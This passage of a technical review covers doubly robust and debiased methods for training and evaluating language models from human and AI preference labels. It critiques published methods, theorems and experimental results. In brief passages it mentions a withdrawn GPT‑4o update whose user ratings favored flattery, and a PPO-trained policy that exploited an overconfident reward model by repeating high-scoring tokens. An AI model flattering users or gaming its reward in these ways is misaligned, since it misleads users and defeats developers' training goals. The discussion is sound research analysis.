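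| Task | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, weak AI annotator | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

DDPO undoes most of the damage from the bad labels, but these are easy conditions. Random flips add noise rather than systematic bias, and they turn a 90% preference into a 58% one, which still favors the right response. Because the human-labelled pairs were a random subset of the AI-labelled ones, the correct weight for every pair was 1, so the experiments did not test the weighting. The "human" labels for the film reviews came from GPT-4o mini.

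The results also lack a comparison with DPO trained on only the human-labelled fifth of the data, which might have done just as well. If each response wins about half the time, flipping 40% of the labels leaves a correlation of 0.2 between AI and human labels. A limit proved by Dorner and colleagues implies that such AI labels can make human labels at most 4% more informative about an average. DDPO subtracts the AI labels at full strength, which is worse for this purpose than ignoring them, because $z-\hat z$ has a variance of 0.4, compared with 0.25 for $z$ alone. These calculations apply to estimating an average rather than training a policy, but DDPO's advantage over training on mixed labels may come mostly from giving the human labels more influence.

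DIPO's results were weaker. It beat the uncorrected version of its objective on all three tasks, but in the main summarization test it scored 71.7%, while a simpler offline method scored 73.1%.

### Image-generating models

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same loss to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The probability of a finished image is too hard to compute, so the DPO loss for these models calculates $h$ from how accurately the trained and reference networks predict the noise in each of the two images.

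Pham and colleagues choose the human-labelled pairs at random, so the correct weight is constant and the loss is unbiased whatever the AI annotator does. They show that the debiased loss is equivalent to ordinary DPO with altered labels. An unlabelled pair keeps its AI label $\hat z$, and a human-labelled pair gets

$$\hat z+\frac{n+N}{n}\,(z-\hat z),$$

where $N$ now counts only the pairs without human labels. If people label a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier is 4. A pair keeps the label 0 or 1 if the annotator agreed with the person. If the annotator chose 0 and the person 1, the new label is 4, and in the opposite case it is −3.

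Labels below 0 or above 1 are risky in training. With a label of 4, the loss falls without limit as $h$ grows. A network flexible enough to treat that pair separately from similar ones could lower its loss forever without learning anything general. DDPO has the same problem. Pham and colleagues rely on the correction spreading to similar pairs, and their training runs were short: 1,000 steps for one model and 100 for the other.

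Under their convergence theorem, the annotator's error affects the trained model's squared error only through that error's fourth power. The theorem requires an annotator trained on separate data, for the same reason that cross-fitting uses separate data, so the diffusion model cannot label its own training pairs.

In the experiments, people labelled 1,250 pairs and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL labelled 3,750. The table shows PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image, for two diffusion models and two datasets.

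| Dataset and model | DPO, 1,250 human labels | DPO, mixed labels | DeDPO | DPO, 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

This table includes training on human labels alone, and DeDPO beats it in every row. However, the gain may not always come from information in the AI labels. Pham and colleagues repeated the test with labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people about half the time, no better than chance. For SD1.5 on FiFA, DeDPO with these labels still beat human labels alone, scoring 21.90. The inflated labels may act like a larger training step, or the difference may be chance. In the other three rows, CLIP labels brought no gain over human labels alone, as the theory predicts.

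With about 1,200 human labels, adding more AI labels hardly changed DeDPO's score, which was 21.91 with 3,000 AI labels and 21.89 with 98,000. Plain DPO's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI labels and fell to 21.69 with more. The correction kept the extra AI labels from lowering the score, but they didn't improve it.

### Leaderboards

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena usually turn comparisons into a ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry score to each model. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define scores directly from $\mu_{jk}(x)$, the probability that people prefer model $j$'s answer to model $k$'s on prompt $x$. The simplest is the Borda score, a model's average chance of beating another model. Leaving aside ties and the order in which raters see the answers, its debiased estimate with $K$ models is

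$$\hat\theta_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{K-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\Big[\hat\mu_{jk}(x_i)+\frac{s_{i,jk}}{\hat\pi_{jk}(x_i)}\big(y_{i,jk}-\hat\mu_{jk}(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $s_{i,jk}=1$ if a rater compared the two models on prompt $i$, $\hat\pi_{jk}$ is the estimated chance of that, and $y_{i,jk}=1$ if $j$ won. This is the DR estimator, averaged over opponents. A judge's verdict can enter $\hat\mu$ as one more input, and the fitted model can learn to ignore it if it is uninformative.

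For other scores, Frauen and colleagues multiply each correction by the rate at which the score changes with $\mu_{jk}$. They apply this to a version of the Bradley–Terry score and to rank centrality. In rank centrality, an imaginary rater keeps moving between models according to people's preferences, and each model's score is the share of time the rater spends there.

Only the Borda estimate is doubly robust in the strict sense. Suppose $j$ beats $k$ 90% of the time, the preference model predicts 70%, and the propensities are right. The Borda correction adds 0.2 and returns exactly 0.9. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the true reward gap is $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ and the prediction implies 0.85. The correction adds $0.2/(0.7\times0.3)=0.95$, for a total of 1.80. This is much closer to the true gap, but the remaining error of 0.40 disappears only if the preference model becomes accurate.

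In 100 simulations at each sample size, the 95% intervals for the uncorrected estimates contained the true scores only 5–20% of the time. The correction raised coverage to 94–97% for Borda scores, 91–95% for rank centrality and 85–90% for Bradley–Terry scores.

Frauen and colleagues then applied the method to Chatbot Arena comparisons of 20 models on 32,980 prompts. The order broadly matched a 2023 ranking, but several models changed places, most of all under the Bradley–Terry version. Nobody knows the true order, so these changes aren't evidence of a better ranking. The result for uncertainty is clearer, because the uncorrected intervals omitted the error in the fitted preference model and so had almost no width.

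The same theory tells a developer which comparisons to buy. To minimize the total variance of the scores, the chance of labelling a pair should be proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_{jk}^2\,\mu_{jk}(1-\mu_{jk})}{c_{jk}}},$$

where $c_{jk}$ is the price of a label and $d_{jk}$ is the rate at which the score changes with $\mu_{jk}$. A minimum probability keeps every pair in the data. For Borda scores $d_{jk}$ is constant, so at equal prices an evenly matched pair should get five labels for every three that go to a pair split 90 to 10. For Bradley–Terry scores $d_{jk}$ is proportional to $1/[\mu_{jk}(1-\mu_{jk})]$, and the lopsided pair should get five labels for every three. A developer therefore has to choose the score before buying the data.

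In a simulation with a budget of 2,000, the rule lowered the mean squared error relative to random buying by 8% for Borda scores, 4% for Bradley–Terry and 15% for rank centrality. With 50 runs, each gain was smaller than the uncertainty in the results. A developer who follows a buying rule also knows the propensities exactly, which is useful even if the rule is no more efficient than random buying.

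### Feedback from people who choose to give it

Users choose for themselves whether to press a button or copy an answer. Researchers on recommender systems faced this problem earlier, because people mostly rate films and products that they picked. They use a DR training loss that treats the prediction model's loss on each rating as the outcome. As Li, Zheng and Wu (2022), in *StableDR*, write it, for $N$ pairs of a user and an item,

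$$\hat L_{\text{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\hat\ell_i+\frac{o_i}{\hat p_i}\big(\ell_i-\hat\ell_i\big)\Big],$$

where $o_i=1$ if the user rated the item, $\ell_i$ is the prediction model's loss on that rating, $\hat\ell_i$ is another model's guess at this loss, and $\hat p_i$ is the estimated chance of a rating. The guesses go out of date as the prediction model learns, so training alternates between the models.

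This loss has the usual product bias, which has no limit when an estimated propensity is far too low. Li and colleagues therefore use a self-normalized average of the observed losses, with propensities that satisfy

$$\sum_i\frac{o_i}{\hat p_i}\big(\hat\ell_i-\bar\ell\big)=0,$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average guessed loss over all $N$ pairs. The constraint forces the weighted average of the guesses over the rated items to equal their average over everything. If the guesses are right, the weighted average of the observed losses is then right too. If the propensities are right, the constraint holds anyway in large samples. The estimate therefore remains doubly robust, and tiny propensities can't make its bias unlimited.

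Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these losses on reward models in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They simulated users who copy some of the answers they like and none that they dislike. The table shows how much of the variation in true preferences each reward model explained.

| Training loss | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
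| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| DR | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| StableDR | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

DR did worse than the naive loss on two of the three datasets. DR requires knowing which labels are missing, but a user who didn't copy an answer may have disliked it or liked it without copying it. Wang, Yang and colleagues had to treat all uncopied answers as dislikes in the DR losses, and propensity weights can't correct wrong labels.

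The ImplicitRM method estimates the probability that each uncopied answer was liked, and updates these estimates during training. Its loss is unbiased if the estimates are right, but the log doesn't determine them. A 20% copying rate could mean that users like 40% of the answers and copy half of those, or that they like 80% and copy a quarter. The method has to rely on the form of its two models to choose between such explanations. It chose correctly in simulation, but a test against users whose opinions are known would be stronger evidence.

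Explicit ratings avoid this ambiguity, but whether a user gives one may depend on their opinion of the answer. Wang, Pan and colleagues observe in *CausalRM* that users give feedback mainly on answers they feel strongly about. Their method models label errors and weights each piece of feedback by the inverse of the estimated probability that the response receives feedback. They report a 49.2% gain on the safety benchmark WildGuardMix. But two users can feel differently about the same answer, and a probability that depends only on the prompt and response is the same for both.

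Suppose 60% of users like a certain kind of answer, and 2% of those who like it leave a rating, compared with 6% of those who dislike it. Only a third of the ratings are then positive. A perfectly calibrated propensity model would give this kind of answer a propensity of 3.6%, but dividing every rating by 0.036 doesn't change the share that are positive. The outcome model also predicts a third, so the DR correction is zero. The estimate stays at 33% instead of 60%, even though both nuisance models fit the log perfectly, because neither describes the users who left no rating.

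The correct weights are 50 for a positive rating and 16.7 for a negative one. Calculating them requires $P(O=1\mid X,Y)$, but the log doesn't contain $Y$ for users who gave no rating. Such ratings are usually called "missing not at random." StableDR's full title includes that phrase, but its propensity depends only on recorded features, so it corrects only the selection that those features explain. For leaderboards, Frauen and colleagues also assume that recorded features explain the selection, and acknowledge that debiasing can't remove the bias if this assumption fails. They suggest reporting a range instead. If the company assumes that dissatisfied users are between one and three times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the approval rate in the example is between 33% and 60%. Ratings from a random sample of users would narrow that range if nearly all of them responded.

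### What the human labels measure

All these corrections move a model towards some set of human labels, which may differ from what people would endorse on reflection. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, show how easily the two get mixed up. They use a few clean labels to estimate the chance that each noisy label is wrong. If $f_1$ is the chance that a good response gets a bad label and $f_0$ the chance of the reverse, they replace a label $r$ with

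$$\frac{r-f_0}{1-f_0-f_1},$$

which is right on average if both rates are. The formula works like the Rogan–Gladen correction, and it has no second model to fall back on if the rates are wrong. One of their examples of noise is a pair of suitable replies, one practical and one comforting. They treat the practical reply as the true preference and a vote for the comforting one as an error, but the people who voted for it may simply have wanted comfort.

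Some labels don't reflect any settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research in which people answered questions they had no view on, or gave different answers when the wording changed. In two datasets of ratings of AI responses and prompts, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. The quantity being estimated therefore depends on whose labels a developer keeps. The filtered labels may not be closer to what people want, because filtering also changes which people the labels represent.

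Other reasons to doubt preference labels have less evidence behind them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a plausible hypothesis to test, that annotators' working conditions could systematically distort their choices. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists as open questions whether labels from paid professionals suit ordinary users and whether repetitive labelling changes the preferences it is meant to record. A statistical review with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out that the standard model assumes all annotators share one set of preferences.

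Debiasing can't help with any of this, because it treats the human label as the truth. Even a perfect correction towards the user ratings of OpenAI's withdrawn GPT‑4o update would still have favored its flattery. A developer can design the human-labelled set to detect unstable answers by showing raters some comparisons twice, either weeks apart or in a different order. The developer also has to ask raters how they understood the question, because one may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean kind, which repetition won't reveal.

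## Training reward models and policies with doubly robust objectives

The models that developers fit to preference labels can be wrong even if every label is genuine. Training relies on a preference model and a reference policy. The preference model predicts which of two responses people will choose and serves as the outcome model, while the reference policy supplies the propensities. Several groups have therefore written doubly robust training objectives. Most of the theory carries over from evaluation, but training a policy against an estimate is harder than estimating the value of one policy.

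### Where the models go wrong

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single reward, so it can't represent a cycle in preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer an accurate reply to a short one, 70% prefer the short one to a friendly one, and 70% prefer the friendly one to the accurate one. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three replies the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) adds that social choice theory gives no general reason to expect a single score to exist.

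Careless votes also violate the model's assumptions. If raters press the wrong button 10% of the time, at most 90% of the votes will favor even a far better response, and the fitted reward gap will stay below 2.2. This seems to happen in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset of conversations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which training on HH worked best when the method assumed that 10% of the labels were flipped.

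The reward model can be too simple even if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry equation. Developers often build it by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with one that returns a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. It can only reward what that network can detect. DPO, which has no separate reward model, can only express rewards that correspond to some setting of the policy network's parameters. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), this makes DPO a misspecified estimator too.

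The reference policy may also be unknown. A public dataset can contain responses from several models, some of which the developer can't run. The developer must then use a substitute, often a model trained to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning). DPO's loss contains the reference policy's probabilities, so a poor substitute harms DPO directly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, samples responses from the policy being trained and makes those with high rewards more likely. PPO uses the reference policy only to limit how far the trained policy moves from it, so PPO depends mainly on the reward model.

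### Learning from numerical ratings

In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) proposed what they believe is the first doubly robust objective for training language models. They used single texts with numerical ratings instead of pairs of texts. They were concerned that people choose what they read. For example, people who use hate speech seek out hateful posts and rate them highly, so a model trained on those ratings would wrongly learn that readers in general like such posts. Crowdsourced datasets avoid this because their creators assign texts to readers at random.

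Let $\rho(a)$ be the probability of text $a$ in the crowdsourced data. The method, DR-CPO (doubly robust causal preference optimization), looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{\pi(\tilde a_j)}{\pi_1(\tilde a_j)}\,\hat m(\tilde a_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\rho(a_i)}\big(y_i-\hat m(a_i)\big).$$

The $\tilde a_j$ are texts from a fixed language model $\pi_1$, so the developer does not need to draw new ones each time the policy changes. The plain version, CPO, uses IPW without the outcome model.

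Lin and colleagues argue that $\rho$ is known in a randomized experiment, which would make the objective unbiased with any outcome model. I think they claim too much, because random assignment determines who reads a text, not how likely the text was to be in the dataset. If $\rho$ is the chance of drawing a text from a fixed collection, it is zero for everything outside the collection, including nearly everything a language model writes, so overlap fails. If the collection is a sample from a wider population of texts, $\rho$ is unknown. In their experiments, they estimated it with a Llama 2 model they had fine-tuned on the collection.

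DR-CPO's results were mixed. On social media comments labelled for hate speech, it scored 0.245, against 0.244 for training on the outcome model alone and 0.230 for CPO. On texts about the Hong Kong protests, where readers rated from 0 to 100 how much the United States should support Hong Kong, it scored 25.2, against 26.0 for CPO. The scores measure the objective that DR-CPO optimizes, so any bias in them would favor DR-CPO.

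Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose between texts from different methods, and compared its choices with people's on the Hong Kong data. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 agreed with people at 0.22, and people agreed with each other at 0.17. GPT-4 was therefore as good a judge as another person, but people agreed with each other only slightly more than chance.

The best evidence for the doubly robust form comes from a test in which the outcome model was deliberately trained on the Hong Kong ratings with their signs reversed. The policy trained on this outcome model alone became significantly worse, but DR-CPO, which still used the correct ratings for its correction, did not.

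### Reducing the noise in a reward model

Ye and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs of responses. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), starts with an ordinary reward model or DPO policy with parameters $\theta$ and adds an auxiliary preference model $\hat g$ that needn't follow the Bradley–Terry equation. Let $\ell_\theta(x,a,b,z)$ be the usual loss for a comparison, with $z=1$ if the rater chose $a$. The auxiliary model's forecast of that loss is

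$$\bar\ell_\theta(x,a,b)=\hat g(x,a,b)\,\ell_\theta(x,a,b,1)+\big(1-\hat g(x,a,b)\big)\,\ell_\theta(x,a,b,0),$$

and VRPO minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell_\theta(x_i,a_i,b_i,z_i)-\bar\ell_\theta(x_i,a_i,b_i)+\mathbb E_{a,b\sim\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\bar\ell_\theta(x_i,a,b)\Big].$$

The loss is the actual loss on the human label, minus the forecast for the same pair, plus the average forecast for fresh pairs from the reference policy. The logged pair also came from the reference policy, so if the developer has the right reference policy, the two forecast terms cancel on average, however bad $\hat g$ is.

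Adding terms that cancel reduces random error. Suppose that in half of the pairs the reference policy produces, the longer response contains useful detail and 90% of people prefer it. In the other half, it contains padding and 50% prefer it. A reward model that uses only length must give the same prediction for both halves, and the best such prediction is 70%. With 100 comparisons, its estimate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, partly because the sample may contain, say, 55 pairs with useful detail instead of 50. A perfect auxiliary model and an unlimited supply of fresh pairs would remove that part of the error and lower the standard error to 4.1 points.

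But the reward model still converges to 70%, which is wrong for both kinds of pair. The paper's theory splits the reward that a trained policy loses into a part due to misspecification and a part due to noise, and VRPO reduces only the part due to noise. "Robust" in the title therefore means that VRPO makes a misspecified model less noisy but does not correct it. If the reward model could distinguish detail from padding, it would fit each rate separately, and VRPO would bring no improvement in large samples.

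VRPO is also doubly robust, but only if the reward model has the right form. Suppose $\hat g$ is right and the developer's substitute reference policy produces useful detail in 80% of pairs instead of 50%. The human labels and the forecasts for the logged pairs then cancel, so the fresh pairs alone determine the fit. The model that uses only length now converges to 82%. A model of the right form would learn 90% and 50% from either mix. Ye and colleagues therefore treat double robustness as a by-product, and they expect developers to know the reference policy.

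The noise reduction depends on the number of fresh pairs. In the example, a single fresh pair per comparison adds as much noise as it removes, so the standard error returns to 4.6 points. Ye and colleagues describe sampling a pair of responses for each prompt. If they kept the same pair throughout training, the improvements they report must come from something other than the variance reduction in their theorem. The theorem also has an error term for the auxiliary model, which shrinks at the same rate as the gain as the sample grows, so a poor auxiliary model can cancel the gain at any sample size.

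They first tested VRPO on IMDb film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. The best possible reward was 1. Policies trained with both the right reference policy and the right auxiliary model reached about 0.95, those with only one right reached 0.8 to 0.95, and those with neither stayed below 0.8.

On HH, they compared VRPO with the fine-tuned starting model, DPO and seven alternatives to DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons that VRPO won, as judged by a GPT model, at two sampling temperatures. At temperature 0 a model always picks its most probable next token, and at temperature 1 it samples from its probabilities. The last column shows how often each baseline beat the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

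| Baseline | VRPO wins, temperature 0 | VRPO wins, temperature 1 | Baseline beats starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 64% | 53% | 90.9% |
| rDPO | 72% | 59% | 85.7% |
| cDPO | 77% | 68% | 84.3% |
| DPO | 79% | 78% | 84.1% |
| IPO | 80% | 75% | 78.9% |
| DPO with hinge loss | 83% | 81% | 79.5% |
| CPO | 95% | 85% | 71.3% |
| ORPO | 96% | 94% | 53.9% |

(CPO here is contrastive preference optimization, not the method of Lin and colleagues.) VRPO beat the starting model 93.8% of the time. The methods that came closest to it, Dr. DPO, rDPO and cDPO, all allow for flipped labels, which suggests that label noise is a large part of the problem in this dataset.

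VRPO used the hinge loss, which replaces DPO's usual loss to keep training stable, so comparing it with the row for DPO with hinge loss isolates the effect of VRPO's added terms. That effect is large, but the terms also bring in a second preference model and new responses. A policy trained only on that model's labels for new responses might have done as well. Ye and colleagues attribute the gain to lower variance without testing this. On a dataset of summaries where the reference policy was wrong, VRPO still beat DPO, but by less.

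When a program can check each answer, as in mathematics, there is no preference model to misspecify, so doubly robust objectives serve only to reduce variance. *ABC* (2026) uses learned predictions of success to reduce variance without biasing the direction of each training step. With as few as 100 updates, it matched Dr. GRPO, a standard method that needs several new answers to every prompt.

### Estimating how often a policy wins

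Xu and colleagues' method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), works with any preference model, whether or not it is built on a reward model. Its goal is the policy's win rate, meaning how often people prefer its response to one from the reference policy. The logged comparisons are between two responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ that both came from the reference policy. With $w_k=\pi(a_k\mid x)/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k\mid x)$ and $z=1$ if the rater chose $a_1$, one comparison contributes

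$$\frac12\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big(\hat g(x,a,a_1)+\hat g(x,a,a_2)\big)+(w_1-w_2)\big(z-\hat g(x,a_1,a_2)\big)\Big].$$

The expectation is the direct method, which samples responses from the new policy and predicts how they would do against each logged response. The rest corrects the preference model's error on the logged pair. The weights have opposite signs because every comparison counts twice, once for each response, and a model that underrates $a_1$ against $a_2$ overrates $a_2$ against $a_1$ by the same amount.

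Suppose the reference policy gives short and long answers equally often, and people prefer the long one 80% of the time. A policy that always gives the long answer wins half of its comparisons with another long answer and 80% of those with a short one, so its true win rate is 65%. A preference model that predicts 50% for every comparison gives a direct estimate of 50%. Half of the logged comparisons are between a long and a short answer. In those, the long answer has a weight of 2, the short one has a weight of 0, and the long one's win rate is 30 points higher than predicted. Each of these comparisons adds 30 points on average, or 15 points over the whole log, which brings the estimate to 65%. If the developer wrongly believed that the reference policy gave long answers only a quarter of the time, the long answer's weight would be 4 and the estimate would be 80%.

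Preference cycles don't bias this estimate, but they make the goal harder to interpret. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the reference policy usually writes C, the policy with the best win rate against it writes B, even though people prefer A to B.

### Comparing the bounds with PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate's bias is bounded by a multiple of

$$\Big\|\frac{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big\|\cdot\|\hat g-g\|,$$

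where $g$ is the true preference function. They carry this product over to training. Write $\delta_\pi$ for the relative error in the reference policy and $\delta_r$ for the error in the reward model. If the Bradley–Terry equation holds, the part of each method's bound on lost reward that comes from these errors is as follows.

| Method | As stated | With the factors from the proofs |
|---|---|---|
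| PPO | $\delta_r$ | $\delta_r/\sqrt\epsilon$ |
| DPO | $\delta_\pi$ | $\delta_\pi/\epsilon$ |
| DRPO | $\delta_\pi\,\delta_r$ | $\delta_\pi\,\delta_r/\epsilon$ |

With errors of 0.1 in the reward model and 0.2 in the reference policy, the middle column gives 0.1 for PPO, 0.2 for DPO and 0.02 for DRPO. DRPO's advantage looks decisive, and Xu and colleagues conclude that its guarantee is more robust than the others.

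In the right-hand column, DRPO's term is smaller than PPO's only if $\delta_\pi<\sqrt\epsilon$. For both methods, $1/\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the importance weights, which the theorem treats as a constant. (For DPO, $\epsilon$ is a minimum probability for every response, a much stronger requirement.) If weights can reach 100, the developer's probabilities for whole responses must typically be within 10% of the truth. An error of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, grows to 65% over 500 tokens. The sampling noise term in DRPO's bound also contains a factor of $1/\epsilon$ that PPO's lacks.

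These are upper bounds, and PPO might do worse than DRPO in practice even where PPO's bound is lower. But for long responses, the theory gives no clear reason to expect DRPO to do better unless the developer knows the reference policy almost exactly.

### Testing the estimate on film reviews

Xu and colleagues tested the win-rate estimate on the IMDb reviews, where they could calculate the true win rate. They trained a language model with 125 million parameters to continue reviews, used it to generate pairs of continuations, and used a sentiment classifier to generate preferences for the more positive one. They then trained a policy on these preferences with DPO. The policy's true win rate against the reference policy was 68.1%.

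They ran the estimator with every combination of right and wrong preference models and reference policies, 500 times at each sample size. The right preference model was the classifier that had produced the labels, and the wrong one returned a random number between 0 and 1. The right reference policy was the model that had written the responses, and the wrong one was the same model before fine-tuning. With both right, the error was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons. With one wrong, the error was larger but still fell substantially as the number of comparisons grew. With both wrong, it was much larger and barely improved after about 800 comparisons.

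They repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the typical error in the estimated win rate, in percentage points.

| | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Preference model wrong | 15.8 | 13.7 | 12.9 |
| Reference policy wrong | 25.9 | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Both wrong | 51.5 | 26.3 | 21.4 |

With 500 comparisons and both models wrong, the estimate was worse than always answering 50%, which can't be off by more than 50 points.

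In the row where only the preference model is wrong, the error levels off near 13 points. In theory it should keep shrinking toward zero, because the reference policy is right. It probably doesn't because Xu and colleagues clipped the weights at 100, which leaves some of the preference model's error in the estimate. For comparison, the small model's policy was only 18 points better than an even contest.

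Random numbers are also a mild form of preference model error, because they average 50% for every pair and so add noise without favoring any kind of response. A real preference model that consistently overrates long or flattering answers would push the policy toward those answers during training.

### Win rates for summaries and conversations

The training experiments used two tasks. Xu and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using a public reference model trained on only part of the data, and to continue the HH conversations, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained one version of DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model and another with a general preference model that allows cyclic preferences.

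On summarization, both versions clearly beat PPO and DPO. The Bradley–Terry version also beat seven alternatives to DPO, with win rates from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO. On HH, the general version did best, while the Bradley–Terry version beat PPO in 57% of comparisons and performed about as well as DPO.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, DRPO beat the starting model 84.8% of the time. Ye and colleagues, whose figures for several baselines are identical to those in the DRPO paper, report 84.1% for plain DPO and 90.9% for Dr. DPO. DRPO therefore had almost no advantage over DPO on unfamiliar instructions. Xu and colleagues expect it to improve with a preference model that allows for flipped labels, which is plausible but untested.

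Language models judged all of these contests. For summaries, GPT-4o mini was instructed to prefer the shorter one if it remained clear and kept the main idea, so a policy could improve its results by writing less. The judge could also miss factual errors. In one published example, a Reddit user complains that a friend used the user's phone to email herself private photos. DRPO's summary says that the boyfriend sent them, and the judge chose it over DPO's for its clarity. DPO's summary was garbled, so the choice may have been right, but it doesn't show that the judge was checking the facts.

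The method that Xu and colleagues used also differs from the one in the theorem because they clipped every weight to between 0.04 and 2.5 during training. If the policy becomes 100 times as likely as the reference policy to write some response, the correction for that response has a weight of 2.5 instead of 100, which removes 97.5% of it. The farther the policy moves from the reference policy, the more its training depends on the preference model alone. This may be why the choice of preference model mattered so much on HH. The win rates show that the clipped method can work well, particularly for summaries, but they are weak evidence that double robustness is the reason.

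Xia and colleagues later extended the win-rate objective to biased AI labels with their 2026 method, DIPO. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues list other extensions, which use raters' response times or keep a relaxed form of the Bradley–Terry equation.

### Why optimizing an estimate finds its errors

An unbiased estimate is right on average for a policy that the analyst chose without looking at the data. But training chooses a policy because its estimate is high, so that estimate tends to be too high, a bias that economists and statisticians call the winner's curse. For example, if 100 policies all have a true value of 0.60, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.02, the highest estimate will be about 0.65 on average.

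A DR objective is especially prone to overfitting noise in the ratings because training the policy changes the importance weights. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with one comparison each, and the two responses to one of the prompts are equally good. The preference model correctly predicts 50%, and the rater picks one response by chance. If the reference policy writes the chosen response with probability 0.001, a policy that always writes it has a weight of 1,000 there. That single vote then adds $\tfrac12\times1{,}000\times0.5=250$ to the sum, which raises the estimated win rate over all 1,000 prompts by 25 percentage points even though the true win rate doesn't change.

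For a policy fixed in advance, this is only noise, because the rater was equally likely to pick the other response and lower the estimate by 25 points. A training algorithm, however, adjusts the policy after the vote is recorded and moves it toward whichever response won. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy is too weak to prevent this, since it would subtract only about 0.03 points at the strength Xu and colleagues used. Clipping the weight at 2.5 limits the gain to 0.06 points, which makes training feasible but also weakens the correction.

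More data reduces this kind of error but not systematic error. Suppose all responses are worth 0.60, but both nuisance models are wrong about 1% of them, and the DR estimate overrates those by 0.20. For a policy that writes those responses 1% of the time, the bias is 0.002, which is too small to notice. If training produces a policy that writes only those responses, its estimate is 0.80, and testing it on new data with the same two models would give 0.80 again.

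Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* how large this effect can be for the direct method. They simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment rule could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. Choosing a rule with a fitted model and then evaluating it with a model still produced apparent gains of about 60%. Published studies that used the same approach on real refugee data had reported gains of 22–75%. The simulation doesn't prove that those gains were false, but it shows that the method would have produced them even if no rule could improve employment.

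In such studies, researchers often fit one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues show that this evaluation can be unreliable even when the models are accurate on held-out data. Two models of the same form tend to make the same mistakes, including where data are scarce, and the optimized policy takes actions that were rare in the data. Of 55 papers they found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their policies with a model alone. They recommend using IPW or the DR estimator on data not used in training, which gives valid confidence intervals in large samples if the propensities are known.

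Language models have the same problem. When Xu and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on HH, they found that a reward model that had become overconfident led the policy to repeat high-scoring tokens. They avoided this by using an earlier checkpoint of the reward model. Their theorem for DRPO covers optimized policies, but it requires a limit on the weights for every policy that training could reach. The theorem's bound also grows with the flexibility of the set of policies, which is likely to be very large for a network with more than a billion parameters.

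Training can take the later evaluation into account. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) looks for policies that have a high estimated value and a good chance of showing a statistically significant improvement in a later IPW test. This favors policies with moderate importance weights. In language-model training, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy has a similar effect, though it isn't directly connected to a later test.

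For whole responses, even an IPW or DR test on held-out comparisons will usually be too noisy. The developer can instead stop training, draw new responses from the trained policy and the reference policy for a random sample of prompts, and ask people to choose between them. With 400 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The result is unbiased even if the models used in training were wrong, provided that the developer doesn't use those 400 answers for further training.

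## What happens when both nuisance models are wrong

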